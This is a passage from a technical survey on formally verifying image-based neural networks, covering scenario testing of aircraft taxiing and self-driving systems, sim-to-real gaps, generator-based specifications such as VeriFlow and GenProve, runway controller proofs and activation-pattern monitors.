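VerifAI is a toolkit that takes scenes from a Scenic program, runs each in a simulator and checks whether the run satisfies a formal specification. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), researchers from Boeing and two universities applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network looks at the image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. A hand-written controller then steers. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline, and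 the specification was:

within 10 seconds, the distance from the centreline falls to 1.5 metres or less and stays there for the rest of the run

The Scenic program varied the two coordinates of the starting position, the heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, TaxiNet met the specification 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway altogether in 9.1% of runs.

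With only six values, the researchers could plot the results against each of them. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning and at a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. It also performed erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. The erratic behaviour disappeared when they repeated the runs with shadows switched off. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failing cases met the specification, so the fault lay in the network.

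Retraining on new images from the same program raised the success rate to 82%. A training set with more scenes near the crossing raised it to 86%, and only 0.5% of runs left the runway. The researchers call the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system.

In the experiment with the shadows, the same scenes from the same program led to different results depending on how the simulator drew them. Nobody would have found this fault in a simulator without shadows, and no requirement on the six values would have revealed that something was missing.

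### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a real self-driving car to test whether simulated failures recur in reality. The tests took place at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, after engineers had built a virtual copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs. The car, which ran the open-source driving software Apollo, had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian at all times.

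Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the specification. The researchers chose seven tests for the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road, and ran each of them several times:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with no failing tests nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

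In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. If the simulation had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a split as uneven as 5 of 8 against 1 of 15 would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulation was therefore informative, but 5 of 8 is a very rough estimate of how often simulated failures recur, especially since the eight runs repeat only two tests. Single results could also be far off. In one test, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the dummy in simulation but came within 1.94 metres of it on the track.

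The researchers replayed the six unsafe runs to look for causes. They attributed four to planning, where Apollo switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. They attributed only the sixth, the collision, to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo's networks detected obstacles from laser measurements, so these tests are weak evidence about failures that depend on simulated camera images.

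To measure how much the simulation differed from the track, the researchers simulated each recorded run five more times, using the dummy's actual timing. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch between two paths in position or time. If this mismatch had a small enough bound, guarantees about simulated paths would carry over to real ones. For the four runs with accurate position data, the average mismatch was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, far too large for this. Even repeated simulations of a single run differed from each other by 1 to 4 on the same metric.

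### Does a real image fit the program?

Track tests are slow. For this scenario, eight people spent half a day on setup and another half day on about 25 runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching existing recordings instead. If a network fails on simulated scenes from a Scenic program, a developer could look for real images of the same scenario and test the network on those. This requires a way to decide whether a real image fits the program.

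The algorithm uses a map of the roads and the image's label, but not the image itself. The label lists the objects in the scene with the type, position and heading of each. A label matches a program if the program can produce a scene in which every object has its own counterpart in the label, with the same values for all the features that both record. The label may contain additional objects, because a scenario with two cars can also occur on a street with five.

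Suppose the road runs due north, and the label puts the ego car at (0, 0) and another car at (0, 12), both facing north. To compare this label with the three-line program above, the algorithm goes through the features in the order in which they depend on each other. It starts with the position of the ego car and asks an SMT solver whether this formula has a solution:

(x, y) is on the road, and x = 0, and y = 0

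If it does, the algorithm treats the position as settled and checks the heading against the direction of traffic at that point. For the other car's position, the solver has to find a distance d. Leaving aside the lengths of the cars, the formula is:

5 ≤ d ≤ 15 and (0, 12) = (0, 0) + d · (0, 1)

The solution is d = 12. After checking the second car's heading, the algorithm evaluates the "require" line, and the label matches if (0, 12) is not in an intersection. If the second car were at (0, 30), no permitted d would fit. The algorithm would then try any other cars in the label in its place. If none of them fit, it would report that the label doesn't match.

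Kim and colleagues divide the problem into steps because a single formula for the whole program quickly becomes too large to solve. Some features must still be solved together. For example, a program may place two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb. The label doesn't record that spot, so the solver must look for one that fits both cars' positions.

They prove that the algorithm answers "yes" exactly when the label matches, provided that the solver always answers correctly. The solver they used, dReal, guarantees slightly less, because headings add trigonometric functions to the formulas and no algorithm can decide all formulas of this kind. dReal either proves that a formula has no solution or returns values that satisfy it approximately. A "no" therefore proves that the label doesn't match, but the algorithm can also answer "yes" for scenes just outside the limits.

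Equations in a program cause the opposite error. Few real cars are exactly parallel to the road, so the three-line program would reject almost every real image. The test programs avoid this by letting cars deviate from the direction of traffic, for example by up to 15 degrees.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues took 700 images of Boston from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Three people searched the images for five scenarios, and an image counted only if all three chose it.

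| Scenario | Images found by the people | Images found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing in front of the ego car | 5 | 7 |
| Ego car on the wrong side, another vehicle close by | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on and 20 more. Twelve of the 20 were correct. The other eight, out of 69 matches in total, were false because their labels were wrong, although the algorithm had worked as proved. In one kind of error, the label put a pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed the pedestrian on the pavement. The algorithm took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, and the five scenarios together took longer than the hour that a person needed on average.

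A match shows that the program could have produced the labelled scene, however unlikely that scene is, because any probability density above zero is enough. The check also covers only the features in the label. The nuScenes labels didn't include weather, so a program for heavy rain would also match dry streets. To learn whether a simulated failure also occurs on real images, a developer still has to run the network on the matching ones. Kim and colleagues describe this step but did not carry it out. The algorithm never uses the pixels, so it can't distinguish a real photograph from a synthetic one with the same label. It can measure a scenario program's coverage, which is the share of labelled real scenes that match the program.

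*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the check to video. It turns each object's behaviour into a state machine with states such as "follow lane" and "change lane", and the solver determines which changes of state are possible at each moment. For example, a program might make the ego car change lanes when a stationary car is closer than a random distance between 1 and 15 metres. At 20 metres, the ego car must stay in its lane. At 10 metres, it may stay or change lanes, because the label doesn't record the random distance. A video matches if the observed behaviour is possible at every step over a period the user chooses.

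This algorithm was right on 16 of 20 short videos. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two models from 2024, were right on 12 and 9, but they had to work from the images and also point out the relevant objects. The algorithm's mistakes again came from the labels, which another neural network had partly predicted. In one video, a car's label switched from turning left to turning right, although the car only turned left. The number of objects also limits the algorithm. The search ran out of time when the program and the video each had eight objects, which can be paired in 40,320 ways.

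### A simulator inside the proof

Sampling scenes can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, therefore propose making the simulator part of the formal property. Let g be the simulator and p a network that interprets its images. The property then has the form

for all scenes c: Φ(c, p(g(c)))

Since c states where the pedestrians are, the condition Φ can require the network to find them. Without the simulator, the formula would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and anyone who had one would already have solved the network's task. Φ can also require the network to recover the whole scene up to a small error ε:

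‖c − p(g(c))‖ ≤ ε

A separate component then decides how to drive. Engineers can verify that component against each country's traffic rules without repeating the proof for p.

In a tiny demonstration, a network received black-and-white images with one-pixel obstacles and had to raise an alarm if an obstacle appeared in the lower half. The solver Z3 proved that the network never misses such an obstacle. The proof took 0.04 seconds for 3 × 3-pixel images, 30 seconds for 5 × 5 and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. Three other solvers did not finish the 7 × 7 case within an hour.

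The formula required only that every pixel be 0 or 1, and did not include the simulator's code. For 7 × 7 images, it allows 2⁴⁹ pictures, while the simulator can produce only the 19,650 with at most three obstacles. The proof therefore covers every picture the simulator can draw, along with many it cannot, so the safety guarantee holds for the simulator. A realistic simulator has no such simple description, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave encoding one to future work. Another option is to replace g with a neural network trained to generate images, since solvers can already handle neural networks.

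CAMUS also requires the simulated images to look sufficiently like real ones and to cover sufficiently diverse situations. The formula does not include either condition.

### Programs written from crash reports

To cover more situations, researchers have begun to derive scenario programs from records of real events. The US road safety agency has a database of more than 2,500 detailed crash reports. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that uses the language model GPT-4o mini to read a report's text and diagram and write a scenario in an extended form of Scenic. An earlier system, ScenicNL, translates police reports into Scenic and uses the compiler's messages to correct the syntax. Other systems start from video. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, covers one in which GPT-4o writes a Scenic program from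 a few frames of a dashcam recording. A second copy of the model compares the simulation with the recording and gives feedback for revising the program.

A program can compile and still describe a crash incorrectly. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, used a language model to turn collision reports into programs. The programs were mostly well-formed, but minor errors remained, particularly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. When the source is a labelled recording, the matching algorithm could test the program more strictly, because a program derived from a recording should at least match it. Even then, the program's probabilities would be a guess, because a single crash can show that two cars were 8 metres apart, but not how often cars drive 5, 8 or 15 metres apart.

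### Right scene, wrong picture

Even if a program described real scenes perfectly, the rendered images could look wrong. A simulator might draw wet asphalt or headlights in a way no camera would record. Such an image is valid, because its scene satisfies the program, but it isn't realistic.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, distinguishes realism, a general resemblance to real observations, from fidelity, which is how accurately a simulator represents selected properties of the real system. The properties that matter depend on the test. Engineers from several companies say in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing how it interprets camera images. Most of the failures on the track came from planning, which fits this view.

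*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures the gap by directly comparing data from real driving with data from setups that mix real and virtual elements, using 12 measures for camera images and 3 for laser data. But images can resemble each other closely and still affect a network differently. For example, a network might steer by the lane markings on real roads and by the kerb in the simulator. Its answers may agree on every test image but will diverge on a road without a kerb. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) therefore proposes a measure called Decisive Feature Fidelity, which identifies the parts of a real image and of its synthetic counterpart that determine the network's answer, and compares them. Adjusting a simulator to improve this measure made its images more similar to the real ones without reducing the agreement between the network's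 answers.

The measure applies to one network at a time, so a simulator that is adequate for one may be inadequate for another. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) therefore examines three networks separately. One steers, one marks the area where the car can drive, and one finds lane lines. The real images come from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and the synthetic ones come from a virtual copy that follows the same camera path frame by frame.

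This comparison needs a real photograph of every scene, but simulators are most useful for scenes that nobody has photographed. *AETHER* (2026), a test system that reconstructs streets from real recordings, can compare the route that a driving network plans from a reconstructed image with the route it plans from the real one, but only along the path that the recording car took. Three metres to the side, there is no real image, so *AETHER* relies on indirect measures: how closely the reconstructed images resemble real ones in their overall statistics, and how well the network still detects other vehicles.

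## A generator used as the specification inside a proof

A simulator draws only what its programmers put into it, and for many kinds of image nobody has a good one. Researchers can instead train a generator on real images and let it stand for real data, so that an image is valid if the generator can produce it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mentioned this option for their own formula. The property of a network N then becomes

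for all z in B: N(G(z)) is safe

where B is a chosen part of the latent space, such as a box. The set of images G(z) takes the place of S in the network proof.

### Joining the two networks

The generator G outputs an image and the network N takes an image as input, so an engineer can join them into a single network that maps G's input z to N's output. A verifier treats the combined network like any other.

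Take images with only two pixels and a generator with one latent number z between −1 and 1:

G(z) = (2 + z, 4 + 2z)

The generated images lie on a straight line from (1, 2) to (3, 6). The network under test is N(x) = x₂ − 2x₁ + 1, and its output must stay positive. For the joined network,

N(G(z)) = (4 + 2z) − 2(2 + z) + 1 = 1

so the property holds for every generated image.

Someone without the generator might describe the data by the box around these points, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 2 and 6. The property fails on this box because N = −3 at (3, 2), but (3, 2) is not a real image, since a first pixel of 3 always comes with a second pixel of 6. A verifier that uses plain interval bounds would raise the same false alarm even with the generator, as it did for the hospital dates.

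Suppose a real camera can also produce the image (2, 2.5). For this image, N = −0.5, which is unsafe. No z gives this image, because a first pixel of 2 requires z = 0, which makes the second pixel 4. The proof is still correct, but the network fails on this real input.

The hole comes from the generator and not from the joining. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, prove for a broad class of properties that the joined network passes exactly when the original network satisfies the original property. They construct their input networks by hand instead of training them. For the hospital, such a network could be

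G(u, v) = (min(u, v), max(u, v))

which produces every pair of dates with admission no later than discharge, and no other pair. A network can compute this exactly, since max(u, v) = max(0, u − v) + v. Nobody can construct a network by hand that produces exactly the possible photographs of a runway, so for images G has to be trained.

### Counterexamples that look like data

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, turned the idea into a general method. Their system trains a model of the inputs without labels, puts it in front of the network and rewrites the property in terms of the model's own inputs. Existing tools can then try to prove the property, or only to falsify it by searching for a counterexample.

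The appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* lists properties for FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. One property requires that when the network classifies a picture as a sneaker, its score for "sneaker" must be closer to its score for "sandal" than to its score for "shirt". In its original form, the property must hold for every possible combination of pixel values, nearly all of which look like noise. A violation on noise refutes the property but is of little use to a developer.

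Toledo and colleagues tried seven tools on two networks with 93 models of the data. Placing a model in front of the network made the counterexamples resemble the data much more closely, although how much more depended on the data, the model and the tool.

### VeriFlow and the most typical inputs

Many generators draw z from a bell curve, so any z is possible and someone has to choose the limits of B. Most generators provide no basis for this choice because they have no way to compute how likely a given image is. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow, a generator that can be run backwards. Every image comes from exactly one z, and a formula gives the image's probability density.

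In general, a flow stretches some parts of the latent space more than others, which changes the densities. VeriFlow avoids this with additive coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into two parts, leaves the first alone and adds a function of it to the second:

y₁ = z₁

y₂ = z₂ + m(z₁)

Subtracting m(y₁) reverses the layer. The layer shifts points without stretching the space, so the most likely images come from the most likely values of z. VeriFlow also allows layers that stretch the whole space by the same factor, which doesn't change their order of likelihood. If m is a network of neurons of the form max(0, v), the whole flow is piecewise linear, and solvers for linear arithmetic can handle it.

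The remaining choice is the distribution of z. Under a bell curve, the density depends on the sum of squares, which isn't linear. Abu Zaid and colleagues use distributions where it depends on the sum of absolute values, such as the Laplace distribution. The most typical images are then exactly those that come from

B = {z : |z₁| + |z₂| + … ≤ r}

and linear inequalities can describe this set. The user chooses a share of the probability, and r follows from it.

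With two pixels and a Laplace distribution, half of the probability lies where |z₁| + |z₂| is at most r ≈ 1.68. Let m(z₁) = max(0, z₁). The image (1, 1.5) comes from z = (1, 0.5), since m(1) + 0.5 = 1.5. Here |z₁| + |z₂| is 1.5, so the image belongs to the more typical half. The image (1, 3) comes from z = (1, 2), since m(1) + 2 = 3. Here |z₁| + |z₂| is 3, so the image falls outside that half.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The property required a small classifier's confidence to exceed a threshold whenever it recognized a certain digit. The classifier violated the property with and without the flow. The solver returned images of noise without the flow, and images that look like a 7 and an 8 when the flow was restricted to the most typical 1%.

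They also proved that the classifier recognizes every image in part of the typical set for the digit 0 as a 0. The proofs covered only part of the set because ERAN, one of the two verifiers, can't represent all of it. Both verifiers finished within seconds, and their running times grew in proportion to the number of layers in the classifier. Enlarging the region of z slowed the other verifier, Marabou, much more than ERAN. Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region for which ERAN needed 20 milliseconds.

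The "most typical 1%" set holds only 1% of the probability, so even a complete proof about it would leave out 99% of the images that the flow generates.

The set can also contain strange images. For 100 pixels and a Laplace distribution, r is about 78, because the sum of 100 absolute values is usually near 100. The set therefore includes the point z = (78, 0, 0, …, 0), although the chance that a single latent number is that large is about e⁻⁷⁸. Solvers tend to return such corners, and Abu Zaid and colleagues found that the resulting images often look nothing like the data. They had more success with a distribution that keeps the sum small for any number of pixels, but they still describe calibrating these sets as a major challenge.

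### GenProve and curved paths between images

The generated images in the two-pixel example lie on a straight line, but a generator for photographs maps a straight line in the latent space to a curve in image space. Many verifiers enclose a set in a convex shape. If that shape contains a face turned left and the same face turned right, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure. The verifier then fails because it has to prove the property for this image too.

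*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents GenProve, a verifier that avoids convex enclosures of the whole set. An earlier version, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020), explains the algorithm, which follows the path through the networks as a chain of straight segments. Wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the algorithm cuts the segment in two. Each piece then stays straight as it passes through the layer, so the algorithm only needs to compute its endpoints.

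This is exact, but the number of pieces can grow very large, so the algorithm replaces runs of short segments with boxes and records what share of the path each box holds. Suppose the first three of four segments hold 20% of the path each, and the last holds 40%. A layer cuts the first and third in two, which makes six pieces. The algorithm puts the first five into one box that holds 60% of the path. If the classifier is right everywhere in the box but wrong somewhere on the last segment, it is right on at least 60% of the path. Cutting the last segment where the classifier's answer changes gives the exact share.

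Mirman and colleagues applied this method to 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities. An encoder turned each photograph into a z, a decoder turned z back into an image, and a detector looked for 40 attributes, such as baldness. The decoder and detector together had almost 99,000 neurons. For paths between pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the method computed upper and lower bounds on the share of the path where the detector's answer stays the same. These bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took less than 30 seconds to compute. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling often ran out of time.

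The path from one photograph to its mirror image looks like a head turning, and along it the answers for 32 of the 40 attributes provably never changed. On a path that added a moustache to a face, the answers for 30 attributes never changed, including "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" stayed the same over at least 83.522% and at most 83.528% of that path.

These results are precise but cover very small sets, each a single curve between two images in a latent space with at least 32 dimensions. When the detected attribute changes along a curve, the detector may be wrong, or the decoder may really have drawn a different attribute, such as a beard. Mirman and colleagues therefore describe the method as a test of either network if one trusts the other, or of their consistency if one trusts neither.

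A path between two photographs can also change several features at once. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) therefore represent each kind of change by one direction in the latent space. They also require the images to change continuously along that direction, and note that ordinary generators hardly meet these requirements without further work.

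### Learning what snow does to an image

A generator has an easier task if it starts from a real image and learns only how conditions change it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator that receives an image x along with z. For a photograph of a street sign, it could return the same sign with more or less snow. The set to check is

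S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

where two further networks, μ and σ, choose the centre and scale of the latent values for each image. The classifier must give every image in this set the label of x. Like the ball around a test image, this is a guarantee about the surroundings of one image, but the surroundings now contain changes that a camera might record.

Image generators usually end in S-shaped functions such as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Earlier methods of this kind assumed functions made of linear pieces. A verifier can enclose the S-curve between straight lines, but the solver may then return a point that lies between the lines and not on the curve. For example, it might return v = 0 with an output of 0.7, although the true output is 0.5. Wu and colleagues' algorithm checks each counterexample the solver returns. If the counterexample is false, the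 algorithm tightens the lines just enough to exclude it and runs the solver again.

They tested changes in scale, brightness, contrast and blur on handwritten digits, and changes in brightness and fog on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Their method proved more than the best existing verifiers. Classifiers trained to account for these changes also had much higher certified robustness to them.

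### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

A guarantee about single images isn't enough for a machine that steers, because each decision affects what its camera records next. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved a property of a whole journey. As in TaxiNet, a network estimates an aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

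steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers, which are meant to capture what changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as the dashes of the centreline. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible combinations of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They used these limits and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach in the next step, and repeated this until the result stopped changing. If no chain of cells leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

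The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

Katz and colleagues had to simplify the problem. They reduced the original colour images from 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). They trained a standard image generator, then trained a simpler one with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. They also changed the specification after looking at the first results. The generator drew odd artefacts when a latent number was close to −1 or 1, so they limited both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square.

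Latent numbers can make a proof more general but also harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares a generator of this type with a model that has no latent noise. The generator's noise also changed parts of the background that don't matter for control, which widened the set of images far beyond what the camera produces. With the same verification tool, the set of states that the system might reach was 2 to 637 times larger for the generator than for the noise-free model. But a noise-free model is only suitable if its inputs determine the picture. If the light can also change, the model needs the light as an input, or the proof won't cover the images that result from those changes.

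### Properties that name other networks

A trained network can also define other parts of a property. For the rule that a car must brake for a stop sign, a developer can train a detector D and write

for all x: if D(x) = "stop sign", then N(x) = "brake"

Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed a specification language for such neuro-symbolic properties in 2022. It uses ordinary logic ("for all", "if … then"), with neural networks defining the terms that people can't define by hand. The verifier combines all the networks used in a property and checks them together.

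The formula above still ranges over every possible image, including noise that D mistakes for a stop sign. A generator can exclude most of that:

for all z in B: if D(G(z)) = "stop sign", then N(G(z)) = "brake"

Xie and colleagues restricted the inputs using autoencoders, which learn to compress images and reconstruct them. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that autoencoders produce counterexamples of similar visual quality to VeriFlow's but provide no control over how typical the images are.

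The proof now relies on two trained networks besides the one under test. If D fails to detect signs covered in snow, the "if" part is false for those images, so the property holds whatever the car does. If D and N were trained on the same photographs, they may well miss the same signs, which is the circularity Wing warned about.

### Real images that the generator can't make

The main objection to all of these methods is that a proof is only as reliable as the generator it uses. Wu and colleagues concede this, but point out that a failed proof comes with a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the generator produced an unrealistic input, the counterexample also indicates where the generator needs more training data.

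This reply addresses only unrealistic images, which cause false alarms. When the generator can't produce some real image, the verifier reports success without checking that image, and there is no counterexample to inspect.

Katz and colleagues therefore used a verifier to search for the closest image that the generator can produce to each of their 10,000 training images, and measured the distance between the two. The distances were small for the generator they used. In the worst case, the angle of the runway's edge line shifted slightly. The distances were larger for a rejected generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline's dashes.

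The generator's four inputs can describe at most a four-dimensional surface within the 128-dimensional space of images, and Katz and colleagues don't expect it to reproduce training images exactly. If the specification includes only the exact images the generator can produce, its coverage is close to 0%, even though the distance to real images is small.

One remedy is to include the measured error in the property. If every real image lies within β of a generated one in each pixel, it is enough to prove

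for all z in B and all e with |e₁|, |e₂|, … ≤ β: N(G(z) + e) is safe

In the two-pixel example, N(G(z) + e) = 1 + e₂ − 2e₁, which is at least 1 − 3β, so the proof succeeds for any β below 1/3. The real image (2, 2.5) differs from its closest generated neighbour, (1.5, 3), by 0.5 in each pixel. With β = 0.5 the proof fails, and (2, 2.5) is one of the counterexamples. Katz and colleagues leave this combination of generated images and pixel noise to future work. Adding the noise would bring back some of the difficulty that the generator removed, because every pixel can vary again.

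A theorem can provide such a β for the kind of generator Wu and colleagues use. If the generator's average training error over the whole population of image pairs is small enough, with high probability some z within a known radius reproduces the changed image up to a small error. The theorem allows exceptions, and the error over the whole population can only be estimated from a sample.

Density thresholds make coverage easier to measure. VeriFlow can run a real image backwards through the flow and add up the absolute values of its z, which shows whether the image belongs to the chosen set. Abu Zaid and colleagues compared these sums for real digits with the distribution that the flow assumes. The two matched poorly among the most typical images, so a set that should hold 1% of real digits may hold a different share. The threshold also excludes unusual real images by design, and some of those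 may be the ones that cause accidents.

Suppose that 3,000 fresh genuine images all lie within β of a generated one, and that a verifier has proved the property with this β. As in the example with 3,000 records, we can conclude that the network is very probably safe on more than 99.9% of the images from that source. Running the network on 3,000 genuine images without an error would support the same conclusion, with no generator and no proof. The proof is still useful because it covers combinations of conditions that are too rare to appear in a sample, and because the measurement of β can be reused for many networks and properties.

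These measurements don't help with images from a different source. Katz and colleagues took their "true" images from a flight simulator, covering a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day to later work. Their proof would not have revealed a fault like TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's shadow in the afternoon.

### How large the networks can be

The sizes below aren't directly comparable, because some of the works count neurons and others count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

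| Work | Images | Inputs that vary | Size of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirman and colleagues (2020) | 64 × 64 | 1 (position on a path) | 98,804 neurons |
| Katz and colleagues (2021) | 8 × 16 | 4 | about 203,000 parameters |
| Abu Zaid and colleagues (2024) | 10 × 10 | 100 | 3 coupling layers, then 1 to 15 classifier layers |
| 2026 verification contest | 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million parameters |

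The last row is the contest's task with generated images of a vehicle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same task and notes that verification research has neglected generative networks. The 2026 version includes vision transformers, which are more complicated than the networks in the earlier studies. The runway network is also still in use. Ladner and colleagues list 60 problems built from it, which test whether its output stays close to a simple linear formula.

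Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, put the contest's networks at a few hundred to a few million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for large language models. The 68 million parameters reached in 2026 narrow the gap, but large language models are still several thousand times larger.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. In the VeriFlow experiments, a deeper classifier added little time, but one of the verifiers failed on a larger region of z. The contest's generator problems restrict all five inputs to small ranges and allow six hours for 21 problems, or about 17 minutes each. A guarantee for everything the generator can produce would need many such proofs. If ten ranges were enough to cover each input, there would be 100,000 combinations, which would take one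 machine more than three years at 17 minutes each.

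## Images checked against patterns learned from real examples

A proof about a generator's images may not cover a new camera photograph, so someone has to decide whether it does. Engineers who test a network with generated images face a similar decision about each image before they use it. Since nobody can write suitable rules about pixels, researchers learn the rules from real examples, often from the numbers a neural network computes in its inner layers.

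### A proof that starts near the end of the network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by the car maker Audi. It takes a camera image of the road and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. Among other properties, they wanted to prove that the network's output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

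The images can have millions of pixels, and no practical formula over pixels expresses that a road bends to the right. Cheng and colleagues avoid both problems by starting the proof in one of the last layers. Let n be the list of values that the neurons in this layer output for an image x:

n = e(x)

Here e stands for all the layers up to that point. The remaining layers, g, compute the network's suggestion g(n).

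The researchers run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the chosen layer. If a neuron outputs 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6, for example, its interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6. The set T contains every n whose values all lie in their intervals. The researchers also train a small extra network h, which reads n and outputs 1 if the road bends to the right. A verifier then tries to prove

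for all n in T: if h(n) = 1, then g(n) is not far to the left

This formula involves only the last few layers and h. While the car is driving, a monitor computes n for each image and raises a warning if n lies outside T. The resulting guarantee is conditional:

for every image x: if e(x) is in T and h(e(x)) = 1, then the network does not suggest steering far to the left

The monitor checks the condition on T, but the condition on h is harder to handle because the property concerns roads that actually bend right, and h may miss some of them. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend that h misses. Then the probability that an image shows a right bend, passes the monitor and still leads to a far-left suggestion is at most γ.

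The network proof in the first section assumed that real inputs satisfy S. A monitor instead checks whether each image is in T, so T does not have to contain all real images. The proof doesn't cover real images outside T, but they trigger a warning, so a warning doesn't show that an image is fake. An image of random noise could also pass the monitor if it happened to produce values inside the intervals, and the guarantee would hold for it as well.

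Separate intervals often allow combinations of values unlike any in the training data. Suppose three training images give two neighbouring neurons the values (0, 0.1), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6). The intervals run from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.6, so T includes the pair (0, 0.6), which resembles none of the three. If the network steers far to the left whenever the second value exceeds the first by more than 0.5, this pair makes the proof fail. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also record the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. Here, the second value minus the first is always between 0 and 0.2, which excludes the pair and lets the proof succeed.

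They used such bounds, learned from images of one stretch of a German motorway in varying weather, to prove the property about steering far to the left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends to the right, and they suspect that the network is at fault. They also could not train a useful h for some conditions. An h meant to recognize vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contain information that isn't needed for steering. They don't report how often the monitor would warn on new images from the same road, which would show the coverage of T.

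### Which neurons are on

Geng and colleagues found that small balls describe handwritten digits poorly. They propose a coarser description of the inner layers that records only whether each neuron is on (output above zero) or off. Images of the same digit tend to switch on many of the same neurons, even when their pixels differ greatly. An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and ignores the rest.

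Their smallest example is a network with six neurons that sorts 20 points into two classes. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off:

| Class | Number of points | Neurons 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 8 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Red | 7 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Red | 2 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Red | 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 |

All green points agree except on neuron 2, so their pattern is 1 ∗ 0 1 0 1, where ∗ means that the neuron may be on or off. The pattern for red is ∗ 1 0 0 1 ∗. No input can match both patterns, because neuron 4 would have to be on and off at once.

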